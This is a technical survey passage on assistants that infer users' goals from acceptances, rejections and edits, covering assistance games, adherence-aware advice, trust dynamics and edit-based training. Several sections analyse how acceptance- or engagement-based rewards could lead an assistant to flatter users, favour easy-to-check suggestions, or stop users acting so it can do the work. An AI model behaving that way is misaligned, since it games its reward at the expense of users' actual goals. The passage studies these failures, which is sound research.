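More acceptances from the same user don't solve the problem. If the user accepts three formal drafts in a row, an assistant that assumes everyone is attentive becomes 99.9% sure that the user wants formal replies. An assistant that also allows for users who accept everything stays at about 63%, and after ten acceptances it falls to 57%. It falls because a long run of acceptances increasingly suggests a user who accepts everything, and such a user's responses are no evidence of which style they want.

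Showing an informal draft next is more informative. If the user accepts that too, the belief about style returns to 50%, but the probability that this user accepts everything rises to about 92%. The assistant should then find out what the user wants another way, such as by asking. To reach this conclusion, it has to keep a belief about the user as well as about the goal.

### Modelling the person as well as the goal

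Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, built a text editor that suggested ways to complete the current word, but only when it predicted that the user would benefit. The hidden state had four parts with three levels each: how frustrated the user was, how much they needed help, how easily they got distracted and how much they preferred to work alone. The first two could change from moment to moment. The last two were fixed traits. Together with the user's general tendencies towards frustration and needing help, they defined 36 user types.

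In this model, whether a user accepts a suggestion depends on its quality, on the user's independence and on whether the user is paying attention to suggestions at all. An independent person may therefore decline a perfect one. The editor updated its belief about the user from acceptances and from other behaviour, such as pausing, hovering over a suggestion, erasing many characters or clicking the mouse rapidly. It then weighed the expected benefit of an acceptance against the expected cost of a rejection:

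P(accept) × E[reward | accept] + P(reject) × E[cost | reject]

The editor showed the suggestions if doing so was better than doing nothing. The reward and the cost both depended on the user's state, so the editor could treat an unwanted suggestion as more harmful when the user seemed frustrated.

In simulations, the editor's belief settled on the correct type for all 36 user types, after about 20 to 150 words. Hui and Boutilier compared the editor's adaptive policy with a rule that showed suggestions above a fixed quality threshold. The adaptive policy did better for 17 types, about the same for 12 and slightly worse for seven. But they drew the simulated users from the same model the editor used to interpret them.

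Frustration was harder to detect in real people. Hui and Boutilier asked 45 people to type on an unfamiliar Dvorak keyboard, and at times added delays, sticky keys, pop-ups or difficult words. Most people who felt frustrated paused or sighed, if they showed it at all, and rarely took the kind of physical action that the editor watched for.

Hui and Boutilier then tried the editor, with parameters partly learned from these data, on four more people using the same layout. Three preferred a version that always made suggestions, although they typed slowest with it and fastest with no suggestions. The fourth disliked both adaptive versions because he couldn't predict when suggestions would appear. Technical delays also made the new editor less pleasant to use. The editor correctly inferred that all four wanted a lot of help, but it still sometimes withheld suggestions because its reward and cost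 functions were too coarse to reflect how much these people valued them.

A similar ambiguity arises when a user turns down advice because of a bias. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that recommends an action and leaves the decision to the user. It has to infer two unknowns from the responses: the user's reward function and the biases that affect their choices. In the user model, the user first thinks of an action a, then switches to the recommended action a′ with probability

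1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Here Q is how good the user thinks each action is, and β sets how reliably they choose the one they think is better. When the recommendation and the user's own idea seem equally good, the user switches to the recommendation half the time. An acceptance therefore suggests that the recommendation seemed better than the user's own idea, which could have been poor.

De Peuter and Kaski's main example is planning a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half the simulated users had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. A user with this bias who turns down a distant museum may still like museums. Over 75 simulated trips, the assistant that inferred whether each user had the bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than a version that assumed everyone had it and a version that assumed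 nobody did.

De Peuter and Kaski also tested a version that could change the plan directly, even when the bias would have stopped the user from agreeing. It produced better trips with fewer interactions, but users could no longer block a bad change, which is serious if the assistant mistakes a real dislike for a bias. De Peuter and Kaski cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferences and biases cannot always be told apart from behaviour alone, but did not test what happens when the user model is wrong.

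### Assistance games at scale

Assistance games extend the hidden-goal MDP by treating the user as a second player who may also adapt. Both players share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the user's action, a_R is the assistant's and θ is the goal, which only the user knows. If the user's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is again a POMDP. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how an action changes the assistant's belief depends on the user's entire policy. The assistant therefore learns little about the goal from a Tab press unless it knows when the user would not have pressed Tab.

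Coordinating both players perfectly is also hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version with many rounds, in which the user and assistant must learn to communicate. Their efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

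Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In the Minecraft building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They first trained an assistant with PPO, the policy gradient method that RLinf used for code completion, but it built almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to avoid acting. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions made it build slightly more, but they warn that this reward could encourage an assistant to stop the user from acting so that it can do the work itself.

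Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A single neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the user will do next, how much reward to expect and which actions look promising. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions before choosing one. During training, the computer picks the goal and can score every block against it, so the assistant receives the true reward rather than the user's approval. With a simulated user, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the user's actions from about 200 to 158.

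User models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained only to finish the house quickly predicted people's actions poorly and built too fast. They completed about 80% of the house in three minutes, while real players completed 25%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning that predicted people's actions fairly well and built at about their speed.

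In a test with real players, the assistant scored 3.1 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. This is good evidence that the method can work with people when their goals are exact and a short recording shows how they pursue them. A writer's goal is much harder to specify, and there is no blueprint to check each sentence against.

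Assistants can use language models to represent such goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an assistant that proposes possible goals from a conversation, removes those that no longer fit and ranks the rest. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that uses similar beliefs about the user's goal to decide whether to act or ask a question. REVOIR simulates how the user might respond to each option and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When users can correct it afterwards, it often acts first, because an acceptance or correction can be as informative as an answer.

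On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately made REVOIR's internal user model different from the simulated user in the test, which is fairer than using the same model for both. But the simulated user was still a language model, which may be more cooperative than a person.

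### Users who are still learning what they want

The models so far assume that users know their goal from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models users who have to find out what they like by trying things. In each round, the user requests one of several options, the assistant decides which option to provide, and the user experiences the result. The assistant sees the requests but never the user's reward. This reverses the roles in autocomplete, where the assistant suggests and the user decides, but both settings raise the question of what a user's choice reveals about what is good for them.

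If users already know what they want and make only random mistakes, the assistant can simply provide the option they request most often. This strategy can fail permanently when users are still learning what they want. Suppose a writer knows that plain paragraphs work fairly well, tries bullet points once and gets a poor result by bad luck. The writer goes back to paragraphs, so the assistant offers only paragraphs, and the writer never finds out whether bullet points are better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases this happens with positive probability.

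They also simulated users with five learning strategies, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how much the assistant changed the user's total reward when it had the right model of how the user learns, and when it wrongly assumed the user already knew the best option.

| How the user learns | Right model | Assumes the user already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
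| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, four of the five kinds of user did worse than with no assistant. With the right model, all but the near-optimal learner did better; that learner had little to gain and lost some reward because the assistant's training was imperfect. The user who switches after every failure gained the most. Switching this way is a poor strategy for someone working alone, but it lets the assistant infer from each request exactly how the last option turned out.

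In another version, the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the user choose. The trained assistant first tried different options so that the user could learn about them, then watched what the user chose, then settled on one. An assistant trained on users who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage. All these users were simple programs, so the results can't be used to predict the size of the effect in people. But the results show that someone's past choices can be a misleading guide to what they would prefer after trying more options.

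### What a wrong user model does

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because acceptance itself gives the assistant no reward. If its user model is right, the assistant also cannot expect to shift its own belief in a convenient direction. In the email example, if everyone is attentive, the formal draft has a 50% chance of being accepted and a 50% chance of being rejected. Acceptance would raise the belief in "formal" to 0.90, and rejection would lower it to 0.10, so the average is 0.50, the same as the starting belief.

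If half of users accept everything, the real chance of acceptance is 75%. If the assistant still assumes everyone is attentive, its belief that the user wants a formal reply will average 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. If it had shown an informal draft first, its belief that the user wants an informal reply would have averaged 0.70 instead. The assistant comes to believe that people want whatever it suggested, even though the reward does not favour acceptance.

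This can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a reply in the right style earns a reward of 1, a reply in the wrong style earns 0, and asking the user which style they want subtracts 0.2. Asking then yields 0.8. After one acceptance, the assistant that assigns probability 0.90 to the formal style writes all further replies in that style without asking. The true probability is 0.63, which is below 0.8, so it should have asked.

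The incentive to win acceptances can also return during training. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation, the program has access to the real goal and can score the assistant against it. With real users, developers may have to infer the goal from responses. If flattery makes people more likely to accept and the user model leaves this out, the developers will take the extra acceptances as evidence that the assistant met the goal. Training on that estimate then favours flattery, much as training on acceptance would. Assistance games therefore remove the incentive only to the extent that the user model, or some other source of the reward, is accurate.

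How accurate the user model has to be depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the user model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if they fall in the worst places. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the user model, so better models of people should produce better inferences.

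Knowing what kind of mistakes people make can matter more than having people who make few. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared inferences from several kinds of irrational behaviour and found that wrongly assuming people were approximately rational harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward because a larger one was out of sight. An observer who assumed that this person had considered both rewards would conclude that they did not much want the larger one.

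A mistake about which options the user had can reverse the learner's conclusion. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the learner takes the feedback to be the worst possible under the true reward, and so moves its belief towards the opposite reward. A writing assistant could make a milder error of this kind if it generated three drafts but the user's screen showed only one. It might interpret the acceptance of that draft as a preference over the two the user never saw.

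In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the user model on real people. They trained copies of a small language model as assistants, each in conversation with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. Other language models scored each conversation. These models could see the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. The setup is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for applying assistance games to chatbots.

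One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The assistant that trained with it earned higher scores in training, but when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Another simulated user had learned from messages that real people sent to chatbots, and people preferred the assistant that trained with it to the untrained version 58% of the time. Suh and colleagues found that using a larger model as the simulated user helped only if the model had learned from real messages.

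The type of task also mattered. On a separate set of requests from real users, the assistant trained with the more realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because such tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends less on working out what the user wants.

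## Users who follow only some suggestions

If a programmer rejects a suggestion and writes something else, the assistant has to continue from the programmer's version, so an assistant that plans several steps ahead has to allow for rejections. Researchers who study this problem usually assume the assistant knows the goal, which leaves only the question of how to advise someone who may not follow the advice.

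### When the best move is bad advice

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe such a user with a mixture policy. With probability α the user carries out the suggestion, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. (α was the reading cost in the autocomplete model, but here it is the acceptance probability.) The probability that the user takes action a in state s is

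α · π_sug(a | s) + (1 − α) · π_u(a | s)

where π_sug is the assistant's policy and π_u is the user's own.

Their example has five states. At the start, going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right earns 1. The best plan is to go right twice. Without help, an inexperienced user would go left at the start and earn 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would choose at random.

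Suppose the assistant recommends going right both times. The user reaches the second choice with probability α. There they go right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which makes the expected reward at that point exactly α. The expected reward for the whole task is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

This value is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 0.5, so the advice makes the user worse off. Its minimum is about 0.44, at α = 0.25. A user who follows half the advice does no better than one who gets none.

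The advice fails because the first suggestion takes the user somewhere they can't manage without the second. A coding assistant could cause the same problem by persuading a programmer to start moving a project to an unfamiliar library, if the programmer then declines the suggestions needed to finish. When α is below 0.5, the assistant should recommend going left at the start, even though it can identify a better route.

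The formula assumes that users decide separately whether to follow each suggestion. If a quarter of users instead follow everything and the rest follow nothing, the same advice does no harm, because the followers earn 1 and the others earn 0.5, for an average of 0.625. In both cases a quarter of users accept the first suggestion, so a developer needs to know both how many acceptances there are and whether they come from the same people.

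### Planning around the user

Dieckow and Murena's solution is to make the user part of the environment. If T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the modified MDP uses

T′(s′ | s, a) = α · T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) · Σ_b π_u(b | s) · T(s′ | s, b)

The assistant's action a now means "suggest a", and the sum covers everything the user might do instead. Standard planning methods can then find the best suggestions for this user. Dieckow and Murena prove that the user will do at least as well with these suggestions as alone if the assistant has the right α and π_u.

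Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already analysed the same mixture, which they call an adherence-aware MDP, where adherence means following a recommendation. In one example, an algorithm recommends a course of action that begins with an unfamiliar step, such as a new medical treatment. A doctor who follows all the advice raises the return from 0.50 to 0.55, but one who starts the new treatment and then reverts to old habits makes a bad choice at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is below 0.50 whenever adherence is under 95%, and it falls to about 0.27 when adherence is just under half.

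The damage can be much larger when a bad choice has lasting consequences. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which recommending the optimal plan is arbitrarily worse than giving no advice.

Their simulation of machine maintenance shows a more moderate effect. The optimal plan is to repair the machine once its condition has deteriorated, but the operator by habit never repairs it. Recommending the optimal plan lost nothing when adherence was at least 88%, but at lower levels it lost up to 13.34% of the return that the best advice would have achieved. When the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it broke, the largest loss was about 4%.

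Partial adherence matters much less when decisions don't affect each other. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in this case the best recommendation is the same at every adherence level. Their result applies to the contextual bandit that Misra and colleagues use for separate emails, as long as users are equally likely to follow every suggestion. If a user is more likely to accept some drafts than others, the best draft to suggest can still depend on those probabilities.

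### Learning how much advice a user will take

In practice, the assistant has to estimate α and the user's own policy. Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with a belief about both and updates it after every action. It samples several possible users from this belief, works out the best policy for each and draws its suggestion from the average of those policies.

The update allows for the chance that the user would have chosen the suggested action anyway, so the probability that they take a suggested action a is α + (1 − α)π_u(a | s). In the five-state example with α = 0.25, a user who is told to go right at the second choice does so 62.5% of the time, but only 25% of the time because of the suggestion. An assistant that counted every match as an acceptance would estimate α at 0.625. It would then suggest going right at the first choice, which would lower the user's expected reward to 0.44.

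An assistant that sees only the finished work can mistake a user's existing preference for a decision to follow its suggestion. An editor that records when the user presses Tab avoids this mistake. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which 400 people chose pension portfolios, found that how close their final choices were to the AI's recommendation depended mainly on how close they were before seeing it.

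Dieckow and Murena tested their approach with simulated users who cross a grid to reach a target while landmarks attract or repel them. When the assistant knew the user's tendencies, advice that accounted for them earned more reward than advice based on the task alone, especially at low α. In an environment with areas that strongly repelled the user, an assistant that had to learn these tendencies did as well as one that already knew them when α was 0.3 or lower. With a user who moved at random, the learning assistant did about as well as one that gave task-based advice. When the acceptance probability decayed exponentially and the assistant could stay silent, it learned to save its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

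In their test of wrong estimates, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated α. That result depends on the task, because overestimating α is worst where following only part of a plan leaves the user in serious trouble. In the five-state example, overestimating α lowers expected reward by at most 0.06, while underestimating it can lower expected reward by up to 0.5. But if the wrong turn at the second choice loses 9 instead of 1, sending a user with α = 0.5 to the right changes their expected reward from 0.5 to −0.5.

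*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the adherence level differ for every combination of state and suggestion. Its algorithm, UCB-AD, at first plans as if the user will follow all advice, then lowers its adherence estimates as it observes what the user does. Chen and colleagues prove that higher adherence never reduces the best achievable reward, so these optimistic estimates lead the assistant to keep trying promising suggestions until the evidence rules them out. The bound on the number of episodes with poor advice grows with the square of the episode length, whereas the bound for a comparable general-purpose method grows with the cube.

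However, the assistant then begins with the kind of error that Dieckow and Murena found most harmful, which harms its early users. A pessimistic assistant would avoid this error but might never learn which advice users would have followed.

Chen and colleagues also let the assistant stay silent, and subtract a penalty β from the reward each time it gives advice. The best policy then gives advice only where it is expected to gain at least β. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, simulated players followed 90% of advice, but only 70% of advice to climb steeply. With β = 0.3, the assistant rarely advised a star-chasing player in the open first part of the course, or a cautious player in the second part, which was full of walls. The rewards in Cursor's 25% example penalise only rejected suggestions, but β also applies to accepted ones, so an assistant gains nothing by suggesting what the player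 was about to do anyway.

### Trust and engagement that change

A fixed acceptance probability leaves out the effect of today's advice on tomorrow's response. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this effect with a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the user's engagement θ, the probability that they follow advice. The assistant observes whether the task is familiar to the user and whether the user's decision was correct. Engagement changes at a rate η:

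- After advice that the user did not need, θ falls to (1 − η)θ.
- After advice that prevents a mistake, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η. It rises by the same amount if the user makes a mistake, whether they ignored advice or received none.
- If the assistant stays silent and the user is right, θ stays the same.

With η = 0.3, five unnecessary suggestions in a row reduce engagement from 100% to 17%. The user will then probably ignore the next suggestion, even if they need it.

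Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions by a user who was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The tasks switched between the two kinds every 20 steps. The user made 91% of decisions correctly when the assistant planned when to give advice, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The reward counted only correct decisions and did not penalize interruptions, so the planning assistant stayed silent on familiar tasks only because unnecessary advice would have made the user less likely to listen later.

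The benefit of good timing was often small. Over a wider set of simulations with the same user, planned timing achieved 86.6% and constant advice 83.6%. When users got only 80% of familiar tasks right, constant advice was the best policy. Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model with people, and it assumes that the advice is always correct and that users can tell what they would have done without it.

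The model also shows why engagement would make a poor reward. Engagement rises only when the user makes a mistake or the assistant prevents one, so an assistant rewarded for engagement would get more reward from a user who kept getting into difficulty.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) models a user who decides alone, revises the decision after seeing the AI's advice and then learns whether each was right. Misleading advice is also likely to reduce the user's trust, and with it their reliance on later advice. But users don't always get feedback. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a person who learns the outcome only if they choose to act. A doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy may never find out whether the recommendation was right, so even a rational doctor can keep overruling an accurate machine indefinitely.

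Following advice can also become a habit. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model apps that recommend a daily treatment, such as physical activity. A patient's engagement x changes from one day to the next according to

x_next = a·x + b·(recommended) + c·(followed) + noise

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the probability of following a recommendation rises with x. Suppose each recommendation is a slight burden (b = −0.2), but following one builds a habit (c = 0.5). For a patient who follows 60% of recommendations, the average effect of making one is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.1. For a patient who follows 20%, it is −0.1. The same recommendations therefore make the first patient more receptive and the second less receptive.

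Pulick and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns these effects, using synthetic patients based on data from a trial about sitting less at work. Simpler methods that did not plan ahead were good enough for some types of patient. For others, planning helped considerably, and in the worst cases the next best method lost two to three times as much reward as the algorithm. The algorithm relies on patients reporting their engagement every day, and writing and coding assistants rarely have comparable data.

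*A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) gives a more general model. The user has a hidden internal state, which can include trust, self-confidence and their interpretation of the situation, and each recommendation can change it. Given a model of the user, the assistant can plan optimally using one belief about the outside world and another about this internal state. Dave and colleagues assume that the user never has information the AI lacks. This is doubtful for writing assistants, because the writer often knows things about the recipient that aren't in the text.

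Their model also allows responses other than following a suggestion or ignoring it. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) similarly assigns a probability to every action the user might take after a recommendation, instead of modeling only acceptance or rejection. For example, a driver may accelerate, but less than the car recommends. The mixture policy cannot represent this, because under it a user who rejects a suggestion does exactly what they would have done without it.

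Some evidence from medicine suggests that advice can influence people even when it contains nothing for them to accept. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one AI system listed treatments to avoid. When it wrongly listed good ones, the share of participants who chose them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, although this kind of advice had little effect overall.

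### What a rejection can mean

Users may reject a suggestion because it is poor or badly timed, or reject a good one because their attention is waning, they distrust the assistant after an earlier mistake, or they prefer a familiar method. Training on rejections of good suggestions makes the assistant less likely to offer them, even though it may only have needed to wait or explain them.

Users may also have information that the assistant lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants at a car parts retailer overrode an algorithm 71% of the time. This reduced profitability by 5.77% on average but raised it for products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the algorithm had little history to learn from. At Alibaba, warehouse workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because it did not take into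 account that some items fold or compress. When the company later adjusted its recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule them, rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The fall in packing time is the better evidence that the advice improved, since rejections could have fallen just because the company was recommending whatever workers already did.

Poor memory can produce similar behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models belief-biased users, who act sensibly on beliefs that have become wrong because they forgot something. A simulated user must look at an object in one room of a maze and later choose the exit that matches it. With a 70% chance of forgetting the object at each step, the user learns to go back and check. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the user had changed their mind.

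Zhu and colleagues' assistant infers from a user's movements how forgetful they are. The error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps. The assistant could then stay silent, remind the user what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful users, and direct those who would forget a reminder at once. But the simulated users forgot exactly as the assistant's model assumed, and real people may not.

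The acceptance rate can fall without the assistant getting worse. De Peuter and Kaski found that acceptance of their day-trip assistant's advice dropped sharply after about 10 interactions, although its estimate of the user's preferences was no less accurate. They think the assistant was probably running out of changes that would improve the trip.

### Easy suggestions and good ones

An assistant that maximises acceptance also has a reason to avoid suggestions that are good but hard to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the acceptance probability as

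1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)]))

ΔV is how much the user thinks the suggestion improves the work, d is the size of the change, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to evaluate. The parameter ρ sets how much this difficulty deters the user, and κ sets how consistently the user responds to the balance of benefit and difficulty.

Suppose, as in one of their illustrations, that a change of size d improves the work by d, the difficulty of checking it subtracts d²/2, and κ is 1. Users are most likely to accept a change of size 1. They accept it 62% of the time, so the expected improvement is 0.62. They accept a change of size 2 only half the time, but the expected improvement is 1. An assistant rewarded for acceptance would learn to suggest the smaller change, and it would also learn less about the user. Responses are most informative about ρ for changes of about size 3, which users accept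 less than a fifth of the time.

Small suggestions could in principle add up to a large one. Zhu and colleagues tested a case where this is difficult, because the easy early steps are the same for everyone and the valuable later ones depend on which of four goals the user has. With five proposals and changes that were hard to evaluate, a planner that planned two steps ahead and learned from each response reached the right goal 51.5% of the time. The best planner that planned only one step ahead reached it 21.5% of the time, and a planner given the user's preferences and limits in advance reached it 99% of the time.

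The short-sighted planners failed because they kept proposing large changes that the simulated users turned down. When changes were easier to evaluate, looking ahead gave no advantage. The experiment is therefore evidence for considering how hard changes are to evaluate, but it did not test a reward for acceptance. In a second task, with two possible goals and two proposals, a planner that anticipated what it would learn from the user's first response always began with a modest proposal to find out which goal the user preferred. It succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but did not anticipate learning from that response.

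All these results use the size of a change to measure its difficulty, but size is only a rough guide. A programmer can approve a new variable name in 50 places at a glance, but may need several minutes to decide whether a single "<" should be "<=". Zhu and colleagues suggest that difficulty in code may depend more on how the changed parts connect to the rest of the program, and that assistants will need to learn a separate measure for each kind of task.

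## What an edit says: a cost, a preference or a demonstration

The edit cost, the simplest way to turn an edit into a reward, is also based on the size of the change. Suppose an email assistant drafts "I am writing to inform you that the report is ready" and the user cuts this to "The report is ready". Ignoring capitalization, the edit cost is seven, one for each deleted word. The number alone doesn't show which words the user removed, but the edited text does. Misra and colleagues describe three ways to train on such an edit: as a cost, as a preference for the new version over the old one, and as a demonstration of what to write.

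### Three training signals from one edit

As before, x is the context, y the draft and y′ the edited version. π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the original model that wrote the draft.

To use the edit as a cost, the developer needs only the number seven. Users have never seen most of the drafts the model could write, so the developer first trains a cost model f to predict the edit cost of any draft. The loss for this example is the squared error:

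(f(x, y) − 7)²

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

To use the edit as a preference, the developer assumes only that the user likes y′ better than y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for learning from comparisons, has the loss

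−log σ( β log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, and falls as the edited version becomes more probable relative to the draft. Doubling the probability of "The report is ready" lowers the loss by exactly as much as halving the probability of the longer sentence. The model can therefore learn to avoid the draft without learning to write the edit.

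To use the edit as a demonstration, the developer trains the model to produce the edited text. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is

−log π(y′ | x)

The loss is 4.6 if the model gives the edited sentence a probability of 1% and 2.3 if it gives it 10%, regardless of the original draft.

The three methods treat an accepted draft differently. As a cost, it gets the best possible score, zero. As a demonstration, it becomes a text to imitate. As a preference, it has no effect on training. Because y′ = y, the two terms in the DPO loss cancel and the loss stays at log 2 for any policy, so an assistant trained with DPO alone learns only from the drafts that users changed.

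### Learning from slight improvements

The assumption behind the preference signal, that users make the text better but not necessarily good, is older than language models. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) builds a theory on it. In one example, a search engine lists pages in the order A, B, C, D, and the user clicks on B and D. The user would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although an even better order may exist. In coactive learning, the system receives an improved answer like this one, but never the best answer or a score.

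How well the system learns depends on how much users improve its answers. Suppose the best possible email is worth 10 to the user and the draft is worth 6. An edit that raises the value to 7 closes a quarter of the gap. Feedback is α-informative if every edit closes at least a share α of the gap, so here α would be 0.25. (This α is unrelated to reading costs or acceptance probabilities.) The system ranks answers by a weighted sum of their features. After each round, it adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts the features of its own.

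Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds the average gap between the system's answers and the best ones is at most

ξ/α + 2R‖w‖/(α√T)

Here ξ is the average amount by which edits fall short of the promised improvement, R limits the size of the features, and ‖w‖ is the size of the user's true weights. The second term halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The first term doesn't shrink with time, so if α is 0.25 and edits fall short by 0.1 on average, the bound never drops below 0.4. The system can tolerate occasional bad edits, but it isn't guaranteed to recover if they keep coming.

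Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked the assumption with 16 students who used Google to answer ten questions. They moved each student's clicked pages to the top of the list, and five assessors judged the pages' relevance. The new order was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the others, the clicks did not change the order. The clicks were still informative when the researchers reversed the results.

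*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements. Its objective is to minimise the expert's effort over time, which is close to the later idea of edit cost.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to language models. Its algorithm, CoRLL, shows the user a draft, treats the edited version as preferred to the draft, and updates the model with DPO. A second language model simulated an expert user. On a summarisation task, the assistant improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each draft. It also kept improving when more than a third of the expert's changes made the text worse.

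In another test, the expert supplied new summaries that were only slightly better than the assistant's. GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for an assistant trained on choices between pairs of its own drafts.

These tests favoured the algorithm, because Tucker and colleagues derived the simulated user's reward from a model that they had also trained with DPO. In addition, most of the bad edits were failed attempts at improvement. Edits from many users who all made the same mistake would be a harder test.

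### Writing the preference down

Training a separate model for every user would be expensive, and it could undo the safety testing that a model goes through before release. For these reasons, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model as it is and learn a description of the user's preference in words. Their framework, PRELUDE, repeats the following steps:

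1. The user provides a context, such as notes for an email.
2. The assistant infers a preference from earlier drafts and edits.
3. The assistant uses this preference to write a draft.
4. The user edits the draft to suit their real preference, which the assistant never sees.
5. The assistant incurs the edit cost.

The aim is to minimise the total edit cost over all rounds. Gao and colleagues propose an algorithm called CIPHER to infer the preference. It keeps a record of past contexts and the preference it inferred in each. When a new context arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past contexts, has a language model merge their preferences into one description, and adds this to the prompt.

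If the cost of the edit is above a threshold, the language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a preference that would explain the difference. For the email about the report, this might be "short and direct, no formal opening". If the cost is at or below the threshold, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used.

The threshold is necessary because a language model asked to explain an empty edit would infer that the user has no preference. But because of it, CIPHER treats every accepted draft as confirmation of the preference used to write it. If a user sends a draft without checking it, CIPHER still stores that preference as correct and may use it again for similar emails.

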